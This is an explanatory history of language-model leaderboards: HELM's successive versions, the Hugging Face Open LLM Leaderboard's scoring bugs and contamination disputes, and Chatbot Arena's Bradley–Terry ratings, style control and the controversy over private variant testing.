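### Smaller and narrower leaderboards

By then CRFM had given up on measuring everything at once. In December 2023 Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced *HELM Lite*, calling the original "quite heavyweight". Lite covered only capabilities. It dropped the robustness and fairness tests because their results had closely tracked accuracy, which saved money but also removed the tests that had exposed weaknesses in TNLG v2 and OPT-175B. It dropped calibration because probabilities were not available for many newer models, and search tasks because they cost too much.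 It used one set of solved examples instead of three, and at most 1,000 items per scenario. It also added tests of medicine, law and translation.

HELM Lite also penalized answers in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed the formatting instructions less well. Liang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format, although they concede that a human reader would not care.

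Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM had far more items than it needed but too few scenarios, so it was safer to save computation by cutting items than by cutting scenarios. They proposed testing a new model on a small sample first and adding items only if it seemed to rank near the top. For seven new models, this gave almost the same ranks with up to 200 times less computation, and CRFM added the method to its software.

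In 2025 CRFM added *adaptive testing*, in which the software picks the next question to suit the model. It relies on a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, in which θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its answer is most informative. If θ is 3 higher than b, the chance is about 95%, and the answer adds little information. Stanford CRFM estimated the difficulties of over 78,000 questions from the results of 183 models. The drawback of matching questions to ability is that different models answer different questions, so the ranking depends on those estimates being right.

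HELM Capabilities, from March 2025, tested 22 models on five scenarios: general knowledge, scientific reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. It replaced the mean win rate with a plain average of the scores. CRFM said that the win rate depended on which models were compared, and that a tiny difference in score could reverse the order of two models and so take a full win from one of them. A model's average score doesn't depend on the other models, so adding new ones can't change the order of those already ranked.

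Averages have their own problem, because scenarios with widely varying scores influence them more than scenarios with similar scores. In HELM Long Context, a September 2025 leaderboard for very long inputs, scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.18 for summarizing novels, but from 0.56 to 0.88 on one question-answering test. The summaries could therefore move a model's average by little more than 1 point, and the questions by more than 6.

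HELM Capabilities also used language models as judges for dialogue and mathematics. The three judges were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and versions of all three were also on the leaderboard. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias if one favors its own developer's style, but a panel without competitors would have been better.

By November 2025, Stanford CRFM presented HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety as its flagship leaderboards. It also had separate leaderboards for Chinese, Thai, Arabic, finance, medicine, and models that handle images or sound. The medical one, MedHELM, came closest to the original idea. Its makers listed the kinds of work done in medicine and made sure that each had at least one dataset, according to Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They had to create 11 of the 31 datasets themselves.

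### Funding and corporate partners

Some of the ranked companies helped pay for HELM. In the Lite announcement, Liang and colleagues thank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 for free credits to run their models, and the hosting company Together AI for credits to run the open ones. The conflict of interest is mild, because the credits are spent on testing the donor's model. But a company that disliked its results could stop giving credits, so the evaluator still depends on the companies' goodwill.

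HAI's Industrial Affiliate Program funded HELM Long Context, and CRFM worked on it with the luxury-goods group LVMH, which had no model in the ranking.

*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) presents a leaderboard produced "in collaboration with Arabic.AI", a company that sells language models. Arabic.AI's LLM-X came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Mai and colleagues do not say who paid for the work or what the company contributed. They also turned off the reasoning mode in models that had one and left out models whose reasoning could not be turned off, so the ranking excludes some possible rivals and shows others below their full ability.

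The result may still be right. A company that specializes in Arabic may well have the best Arabic model, the benchmarks were already public, and readers can inspect every prompt and response. In June 2026 the team fixed a bug that had left out the passage for some reading questions, and reported that some scores changed slightly. HELM Arabic was unusually transparent, but it was not independent of Arabic.AI, and the team should have published the terms of the collaboration.

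### Maintenance since June 2026

Liang and colleagues wanted HELM to be a continuously updated "living benchmark," but the project went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers now maintain the software as time allows. They still accept important bug fixes and connections to notable new models, but they will not add features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards. The rankings remain online but do not include models released since then.

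Stanford CRFM warns that tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it and can check its score only from HELM's published prompts and outputs.

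## 2023 to 2025: The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Unlike HELM, whose team chose which models to test, the leaderboard left much of that choice to the public. Anyone could submit a downloadable model hosted on the company's website, and Hugging Face would test it for free.

The leaderboard started as an internal tool. Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, who worked on reinforcement learning at Hugging Face, wanted to compare their results with published scores but could not reproduce them. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, most of the published scores came from prompts or settings that suited the developers' own models. Beeching and Tunstall tested some models by hand under identical conditions and put the results on a web page. Outside interest was so strong that about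 six weeks later two colleagues, Clémentine Fourrier and Nathan Habib, took over the page and turned it into an automatic service.

Fourrier said in *Benchmarks 201*, a July 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the founders had simply picked benchmarks that kept appearing in papers. The early leaderboard ranked models by their average score on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions).

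Submitted models joined a queue. Hugging Face's computers ran EleutherAI's harness on each in turn, stored the results in a public dataset and updated the ranking. The tests had the lowest priority on the company's research cluster, so any other job could interrupt them. By mid-2024, Fourrier said, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took about two hours and one with 70 billion took about twenty. At the public rental price of roughly $100 an hour, that comes to about $200 and $2,000 per model. Hugging Face's real cost was much lower because the machines would otherwise have been idle.

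By June 2024 the leaderboard had tested about 7,400 models, and more than 2 million people had visited it in ten months. Developers paid nothing, and Fourrier said startups occasionally wrote to thank the team because their rank had helped them raise funds. Hugging Face also trained its own models, so it had some stake in the rankings. The leaderboard's main safeguard was that anyone could download the results and rerun the tests.

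### Three MMLU scores for one model

In June 2023 users noticed that LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's LLaMA models, had a much lower MMLU score on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. To find out why, the maintainers ran eight models through three evaluation programs, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes. One was the Berkeley MMLU team's original code, which Meta had adapted. The others were HELM and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used.

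All three programs showed the model five solved examples, then the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, such as US foreign policy. The harness left that line out and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in what they did next:

- The original code compared the probabilities of four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. If the model's likeliest next word was something irrelevant, such as "Zygote", the program ignored it.
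- HELM had the model write its answer and checked it against the correct letter. "Zygote" was simply wrong.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

The harness's rule could reject an answer that the original code accepted. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives the letter A a log-probability of −0.5 and the letter D −1.5. The original code picks A. The harness also adds the log-probability of each option's text. If that is −9 for A's long text and −7 for D's shorter text, the totals are −9.5 and −8.5, and the harness picks D.

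| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, so it made little difference whether the model had to write the letter itself. The harness narrowed the range of scores, lowering LLaMA-65B's by about 15 points and raising GPT-NeoX-20B's by 7, probably because weak models that couldn't use the letters could still get some information from the text of the options. Falcon-40B lost only 3 points and moved from third place to first. The comparison doesn't show why Falcon-40B's score fell so much less than those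 of the LLaMA models, and the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap because the harness also used a different prompt.

Volunteers had meanwhile rewritten the harness's MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face retested every model with it. Testing all the models the same way had not been enough to show which was best. According to Fourrier, later trials found that changing only the format of MMLU prompts moved scores by as much as 30 points.

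### The DROP benchmark

In late 2023 Hugging Face added three more benchmarks: Winogrande (everyday reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (reading). Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on everything else. The maintainers investigated with help from a team called Zeno, which went through the outputs of five models (Hugging Face, *Open LLM Leaderboard*).

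DROP's score measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer. Before comparing the words, the program converts numbers to a standard form, so that "10" becomes "10.0". But it separated words only at spaces, not at line breaks. If a model wrote "10" and then "Passage" on a new line, the program treated the two as one word and did not recognize the number. It later compared the model's "10" with the reference's "10.0" and found no match.

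The other fault was that the harness stopped the model at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 was therefore cut to 12, and none of the five models got any decimal answers right. Good models also lost points for following the format of the solved examples too closely. After answering, they began to invent the next passage and question, and the harness counted everything up to the next full stop as part of the response.

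When the maintainers cut the stored outputs at the first line break instead, DROP scores were consistent with the other benchmarks. But this could not restore the missing parts of decimal numbers, and a proper fix required rerunning more than half of the examples. The update that added the three benchmarks had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. EleutherAI's code followed DROP's official code very closely, so Hugging Face concluded that someone would have to write a new version of the scoring. It removed DROP three weeks after adding it.

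GSM8K had a similar fault that stayed in the ranking for longer. The harness ended a model's output at a colon, which cut off wordy models before they reached the answer. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on GSM8K and later did well on a much harder mathematics test.

### Climbing the ranking

By December 2023 the top places belonged largely to reworked versions of other people's models. Their makers had *fine-tuned* an existing model, meaning that they trained it further, or *merged* several models by combining their parameters. A user called xxyyy123, in *Brainstorming*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, complained that the ranking no longer showed which open models were good. Another user in the thread compared Mistral-7B with the best fine-tuned version of it on each benchmark:

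| Benchmark | Largest gain over Mistral-7B (points) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.6 |
| ARC | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5.1 |
| Winogrande | 4.2 |
| MMLU | 1.1 |

Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A general improvement would have been more even, so the pattern suggests that people were training for the test, though not necessarily cheating. Practice on other mathematics problems can make a model better at mathematics. xxyyy123 accepted such practice for GSM8K but objected to training on the test's own questions with only the numbers changed. Hugging Face later confirmed that some popular fine-tuning datasets contained material from both benchmarks, so a developer could have contaminated a model without knowing it. Anyone who merged that model into another would have passed on the contamination.

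A large number of entries also inflates the top scores. If 100 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above their true level.

A staff member admitted in the thread that the leaderboard had a contamination problem and promised tools to detect it, but it is hard to find out what data a model was trained on. The maintainers told TNTOutburst in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?* that they had then put the discussions on hold while they built their own test software, lighteval. Alina Lozovskaia, another maintainer, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* that no detection method was yet well established, and that the team benefited from users who flagged suspicious scores. Strict enforcement could also have removed one of the best models on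 the board, Yi-34B, which had a 94% chance of being contaminated according to an estimate cited by one user.

### "Useless for real usage"

The research firm SemiAnalysis had attacked the leaderboard earlier in 2023, accusing Hugging Face of tricking the open-source movement into "creating a bunch of models that are useless for real usage". In a follow-up interview, the critique's author said that people were fine-tuning models on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announcing they had matched GPT-4. In this view, Hugging Face should either take the leaderboard down or use far better tests.

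Nathan Lambert, a Hugging Face researcher who disclosed that he had worked on the leaderboard, replied in his newsletter Interconnects with *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. He mainly argued that nobody would find a good model from an unknown team without a ranking, because it would have almost no downloads. Small companies can't easily afford to test hundreds of models, so a free rough comparison gives them a place to start. He thought practical users would mostly look at pretrained models, which they could fine-tune themselves, and would ignore much of the noise from the fine-tuned entries. Users also policed the board, for example by plotting MMLU scores against model size to find outliers. If a company boasted about a narrow lead, he saw that as a fault in the company's messaging.

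The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the ranking misled people, and much less about the tests themselves. In an earlier post, Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, Lambert had written that neither this leaderboard nor Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, gave a company enough information for a final decision. But Lambert doubted that the ranking misled anyone in a way that mattered. Fourrier's thank-you letters are evidence against this, since investors who fund a startup because of its rank are using the rank as more than a rough first filter. SemiAnalysis also overstated its case. Training for GSM8K and TruthfulQA inflates a model's average without making the model useless, and the passages Lambert quotes contain no evidence about how the models performed in use. The discovery argument is strong for pretrained models but weak for the fine-tuned and merged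 models that came to fill the top ranks.

### Version 2

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, contamination had affected GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU's answer key. Fourrier pointed out that these errors made very high MMLU scores suspicious. People had been marked wrong on some questions because the official answer was wrong, so a model that scored well above humans had probably learned some of the mistakes.

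| Benchmark in version 2 | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge and reasoning questions with ten options |
| GPQA | Answer expert-written science questions with four options |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics |
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions, such as including a given word |
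| BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 varied tasks in reasoning and language |

The computing budget influenced this list. Fourrier said that running the full MATH set would have taken several hours even for a small model, so the team kept only the hardest level. The team also preferred multiple-choice tests because comparing the probabilities of the listed answers takes much less compute than having a model write its own.

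The old scores did not carry over. Hugging Face first tested a "maintainer's choice" list of models from large companies, startups and well-known volunteers, rather than all 7,400 earlier models, and then reopened submissions. Users could now vote on which models to test next. Voting kept large numbers of near-identical variants from blocking the queue, but it also favored developers who already had a following, which fits poorly with Lambert's argument that the leaderboard was a way to find unknown models.

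#### Scores above chance

Version 2 also changed how the average worked. On a test with four options, guessing earns 25%, while on a test with written answers it earns almost nothing. Hugging Face put both on the same scale with this formula:

normalized score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A raw score of 30% on a four-option test normalizes to 100 × 5/75, or 6.7. A raw score of 37% on a ten-option test normalizes to 100 × 27/90, or 30. The raw scores are similar, but the first is barely better than guessing. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the leaderboard recorded any result below chance as zero. For MuSR, whose three kinds of puzzle have two, five and three options, it normalized each part separately and averaged the results.

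Normalization can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. After normalization, A has 0 and 4, and B has 10 and 0, so B leads with an average of 5 to A's 2. The normalized ranking is better because A's raw advantage came almost entirely from guessing.

The weight that normalization gives a benchmark depends only on its chance level. Each raw percentage point above chance adds 2 points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and 1 on a written one, whether the model is near the bottom of the scale or near the top. Lozovskaia's statement to InfoQ that normalization gives more weight to harder benchmarks, where models are close to chance, is therefore not quite right. Normalization also magnifies random error by the same factors.

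#### How far the ranks moved

Some models moved by as many as 50 places between the two versions. Latent Space's hosts thought the most likely reason was that developers had fitted their models to the old tests. Hugging Face listed five models from the old top ten whose positions were fairly stable. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first in the new ranking with an average score of 43.02, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67.

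The reshuffle gives SemiAnalysis's complaint some support, but it does not show how much cheating there was. Hugging Face had changed the benchmarks, the averaging and several faulty scoring rules at once, and had added support for *chat templates*, the formatting that chatbots expect around a user's message. Any of these changes could have moved a model up or down.

A model's score could also fall because of a new fault in the grading. For the MATH problems, a model had to end with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and finished "I hope it is correct". A program then extracted the answer and compared it with the key. Many models worded the sentence differently or put the answer in a box, as mathematicians often do, and got no credit. The program also failed to match 1/3 with 0.333333, or "k = 1" with "1". The user SandInTheDunes reported suspiciously low mathematics scores in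 *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, and the staff replied that such models weren't following the format of the examples.

That explanation was correct, but the benchmark was supposed to measure mathematics. In February 2025 the team switched to a better answer checker and rescored all 3,751 models submitted to version 2. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reported that the average model gained 61 problems out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top four models overall kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more. These moves were larger than the 50 places between versions, though on a longer list, and contamination did not cause them. The correction took three lines of code, and the leaderboard had ranked models on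 the faulty scores for about eight months.

### The closures of 2025

A month later, on 13 March 2025, the leaderboard closed to new submissions with 4,576 models in version 2, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The maintainers said they closed it because models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, and the six benchmarks did not test those abilities. This reason is convincing because version 2 scored most of its questions from answer probabilities, a method that does not suit models that reason in writing first. Agent tasks, which take many steps, would also have needed far more computing than Hugging Face's spare capacity could reliably supply.

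The team had originally planned to replace the tests again. When a Latent Space host worried in 2024 that MMLU-Pro would last only a year, Fourrier answered that the team would then make a version 3. Version 2 lasted about nine months and had no successor of the same kind. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the leaderboard tested more than 11,000 models in total.

The day after the closure, a Hugging Face employee who posts as burtenshaw recommended specialized leaderboards run by other groups, including ones for agents and for models that handle images. Burtenshaw called this more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". One user replied angrily that the alternatives ranked the big providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own. Specialized leaderboards can test agents or image models better than the old board did, but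 the complaint was reasonable because burtenshaw's list included no general service that would test almost any open model for free. Hugging Face tried a different approach with Community Evals in 2026.

Other public leaderboards closed in the same months. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, had hosted rankings for academic benchmarks. It announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive them at the end of April 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new entries. Ai2 later moved the date to mid-May and gave no reason in either notice. Papers with Code, a site where researchers found papers together with their code and benchmark results, shut down in July. HyperAI reported that many users learned of the closure only when the site stopped working, and that Hugging Face and Meta launched a replacement called Trending Papers.

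## 2023 to 2026: Chatbot Arena, ranking by public vote, and the dispute over private testing

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many faults came from the programs that compared a model's output with the key. Visitors to Chatbot Arena's website put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer, and a formula turns the votes into a ranking. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in spring 2023. The project later became a company and changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. In 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

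Chatbot Arena gained influence faster than it developed rules. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that billions of dollars of investment depended on Arena scores by April 2025, when researchers published a long critique of the ranking.

### The blind vote

A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models it has chosen. The answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

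Ranking by public vote avoids some of the problems of fixed benchmarks. New prompts arrive every day, so a developer can't simply train on the test. No program has to extract an answer from the response, because a voter reads it and can see that "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" mean the same thing.

LMArena filters out votes that could distort its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for prompts that try to expose a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", which removes less than 4% of votes. A second filter removes about 10% of votes to keep repeated prompts, such as a puzzle one user sends hundreds of times, from getting too much weight. Since September 2025 the site has also discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

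### From votes to Arena scores

Arena uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model gets one score. If A's score is Δ points higher than B's, the chance that A wins a vote between them is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A 50-point lead over B means A should win 57% of votes, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The formula also gives an estimated lead from vote counts. If A wins 570 of 1,000 votes against B, its estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(570/430), or about 49 points.

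Arena scores its hundreds of models with the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1,400 has no meaning on its own. People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that the site used at first. Elo updates ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, while Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once.

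Small leads on the leaderboard make little difference to a user. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that only 50 points separated the top 50 models in early May 2026. By the formula, the first-place model would beat the fiftieth in just 57% of votes. Arena now shows a *rank spread* beside each rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the models' confidence intervals. This improves on a bare list, although companies are unlikely to mention the spread when they announce a first-place rank.

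### One number per model

The Bradley–Terry model can compare AI models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between them. This requires wins and losses to connect all the models, directly or through shared opponents. The votes must also be a fair sample of each model's results, and a model's strength must not depend much on which model it faces or what people ask.

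The last condition fails in a predictable way. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because two versions of a model give similar answers, so voters decide on the few points where one is better. Personal taste matters more when the models are very different.

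Bakshi and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier on the score gap:

| Relationship between the models | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 |
| Unrelated models | 1.00 |

If two versions are 50 points apart, the better one should therefore win about 60% of decisive votes rather than the predicted 57%, as if the gap were 68 points. Anyone deciding whether to upgrade to a new version gets odds that are too close to even. The multiplier for versions falls to 1.19 when each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the flaw affects the predicted odds much more than the ranking.

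Differences between groups of voters could matter more. Moondra and colleagues analyzed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate rankings for different groups. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when only votes from one language family counted. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

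The more dramatic claims by Moondra and colleagues call for caution. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair of models, and treat this as a sign that the overall ranking is misleading. But if the better model in a typical pair wins 64% of the time, the 36% of votes for the weaker model cancel an equal number for the better one, which gives 72% without any disagreement between groups. Some of their language groups are also tiny. Fifty votes among 52 models would give each model about two appearances, so chance alone could produce huge gaps in score. They found smaller gaps in random groups of votes, so language probably matters, but the exact ranks for languages with few votes are unreliable. A reader who works mainly in one widely used language would do better to use Arena's separate ranking for it, if there is one.

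### Correcting for length and style

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. By 2024 this preference seemed to be distorting the ranking. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than its users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that correcting for length and formatting changed the order.

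The correction, called *style control*, adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Δ + S)/400))

S is the advantage, in points, that A gets from differences in length and formatting. Arena uses the votes to estimate the value of each feature and the models' scores together. This is possible because a model's answers vary in style from one prompt to the next. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a raw lead of about 70 points. If A's longer answers account for 40 of those points, the corrected lead is 30, and A should win 54% of votes when the answers are similar in style.

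The corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). In 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described a further correction for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds.

These corrections can remove too much or too little. A long answer may win because it contains a useful warning that the short one lacks, and style control can wrongly attribute part of that advantage to length. Flattery or false confidence may win votes without affecting any feature that the correction measures. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that hidden factors, such as a link between positive wording and answer quality, may remain.

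### What voters can judge

Each vote records which of two answers a person preferred after reading both, so votes are useful evidence about conversation, tone, clarity and whether the model did what the person wanted. They are weak evidence about accuracy, because a visitor who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of two confident answers is right. They are also weak evidence about long tasks, since the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time of the 2025 critique.

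Chatbot Arena's voters are self-selected, and they choose their own questions. In one released set of 33,000 prompts, dozens mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. A company that wants a model for customer service or legal work can't assume that its own users would vote the same way.

The scores only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether any model is good enough for a given use. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among individual voters whom the researchers could track, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. People seem to have become harder to please as better models came out.

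The ranking was much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes on these pairs showed no trend. Relative votes are therefore a better basis for a leaderboard than scores out of ten, which would slowly fall for an unchanged model.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena's treatment of developers, concluding that a few large companies had advantages that other participants did not know about. The paper combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

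Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models are in the ranking. Singh and colleagues disclose this and explain that the study began with a complaint. In late 2024 they asked the organizers why one of their models appeared in unusually few battles, and learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. Cohere's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the interpretation closely, but the main counts don't depend on anyone's good faith, and Arena disputed few of them.

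#### Private variants

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site and traced the anonymous models in them to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate image leaderboard. The startup Reka had one, and academic groups had none.

A developer could test all its variants, see their scores and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy. The highest score will tend to be too high even if every variant is equally good, as with the many near-identical entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

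They tested this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

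The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score and 15 for the difference. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is slightly more than two standard errors. It probably reflects some real difference, but Singh and colleagues say they show the extremes of the scores, which weakens the evidence.

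#### Shares of the data

Each battle also gives developers information. A company that runs its own model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to it, and it can use those prompts to find out what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. (The parameters of an *open-weight* model are public; a fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data.)

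Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any Reka model. Private variants added to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Last month's prompts are useful because people repeat themselves. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. New questions therefore protect against contamination less well than they seem to.

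To estimate how much Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then gave each copy 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark of difficult Arena questions, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
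|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. Singh and colleagues see this as evidence of *overfitting*, in which a model improves on a particular test but not in general. However, MMLU is a poor check for overfitting here, because a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning any new facts. A test using real user requests from another source would have been more informative.

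#### Retired models

Arena regularly retires models from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the project's public code listed only 47 as retired. The organizers had not told the developers about the others, and this was a more serious problem than the bias against open models, which was modest. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

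Retiring a model can also distort the scores that remain. If the share of programming questions rises after a strong programming model retires, its score will still reflect the old mix of questions, and so will the scores of the models it played against. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. They chose the models' strengths for the demonstration, including one model that won 90% of its battles against a rival on one task and 20% on the other, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena. But Arena's mix of prompts has changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

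### How much luck private testing adds

The effect of picking the luckiest variant is easy to estimate. Suppose a variant plays n battles against equally good opponents whose scores are already known. Its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near a 50% win rate, each extra Arena point raises the chance of winning by ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144. Dividing the first number by the second gives the standard error in Arena points:

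standard error ≈ 347 / √n

The standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If errors are normally distributed, the highest score among equally good variants will exceed their true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with 10, 2.00 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

| Number of equal variants | Average luck of the best one, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
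|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

If 27 variants each get 1,000 votes, the winner looks about 22 points better than it is, though ties would make this somewhat smaller. A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it can move a model up many places when the top 50 are separated by 50 points.

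The boost from this luck shrinks as people cast new votes. It falls from 22 points to about 7 if Arena adds 2,000 votes from after the release to the original 1,000, and it disappears immediately if Arena counts only the new votes.

Real variants are rarely equal. If the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same 11 points of noise, the winner will score about 46 points above the group's average. Roughly 11 of those points are luck, and the other 35 are a real advantage with Arena's voters that new votes won't remove. The company may have found a better model, or it may have found the variant whose jokes, enthusiasm or formatting please voters most, and more votes from the same public can't distinguish the two.

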